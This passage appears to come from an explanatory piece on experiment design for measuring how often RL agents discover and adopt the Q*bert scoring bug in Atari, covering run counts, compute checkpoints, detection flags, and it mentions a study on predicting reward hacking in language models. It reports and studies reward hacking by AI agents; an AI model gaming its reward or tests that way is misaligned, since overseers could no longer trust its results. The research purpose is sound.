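This gives 32 runs per method, or about 38 with an allowance for the small counts. If each run uses 4,000 processor-hours, as the Freiburg runs did, 32 runs take 128,000 processor-hours, or just under two weeks on 400 processors for each method. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 10 per cent versus 20, would take about 200 runs per method.

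Some studies do include hundreds of runs. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when language models will start to hack their rewards, uses 325 training runs that took an estimated 9,000 GPU hours, or about 28 each. Faster hardware would also make repeated Atari runs easier. IBM's machine played six billion frames in two and a half hours, so 32 runs of that length would take 80 hours.

The effect of the rules should be tested separately. Half the runs of each method could follow the Freiburg rules, and the other half could clip rewards and end training episodes at a lost life. Sixteen runs in each of the four groups would still give 32 for each method and 32 for each set of rules, and runs can be pooled this way as long as the rules affect both methods in roughly the same way. Discounting is harder to equalise, because most RL methods need some of it to learn, but the experimenters could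 at least try a factor much closer to 1.

To test the effect of compute, researchers would check every run at, say, 200 million, one billion and five billion frames and record when the exploit first appears. Checks of the same run are not independent, so the analysis should use the time to the first exploit instead of treating each snapshot as a new run. Another group could divide the same five billion frames among ten short runs. This would show whether restarting finds the exploit more often than continuing one long run, as the plateaus suggest. Varying the number of offspring per round, with the total number of games held constant, would show whether using many processors at once affects anything besides speed.

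Scores alone are not enough to count exploits, so the software should record every reward and flag any game in which points keep arriving for a minute without a new pyramid. The flag would measure discovery when applied to all candidates and all training games, and adoption when applied to the final policy. If a policy uses the bug in one game out of twenty, 30 test games, the number used in the Freiburg study, would miss it about a fifth of the time, whereas 100 games would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. Somebody would also have to watch videos of every final policy, since the flag detects only one bug.

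Even a clear result would apply to only one bug in one game. Krull, Elevator Action and Road Runner would be good additions because researchers have already described how agents exploit them. The exploits also require different skills. The Q*bert bug depends on finishing a round at the right moment, the loop in Elevator Action on a series of timed jumps, and the trick in Road Runner on dying in the right place.
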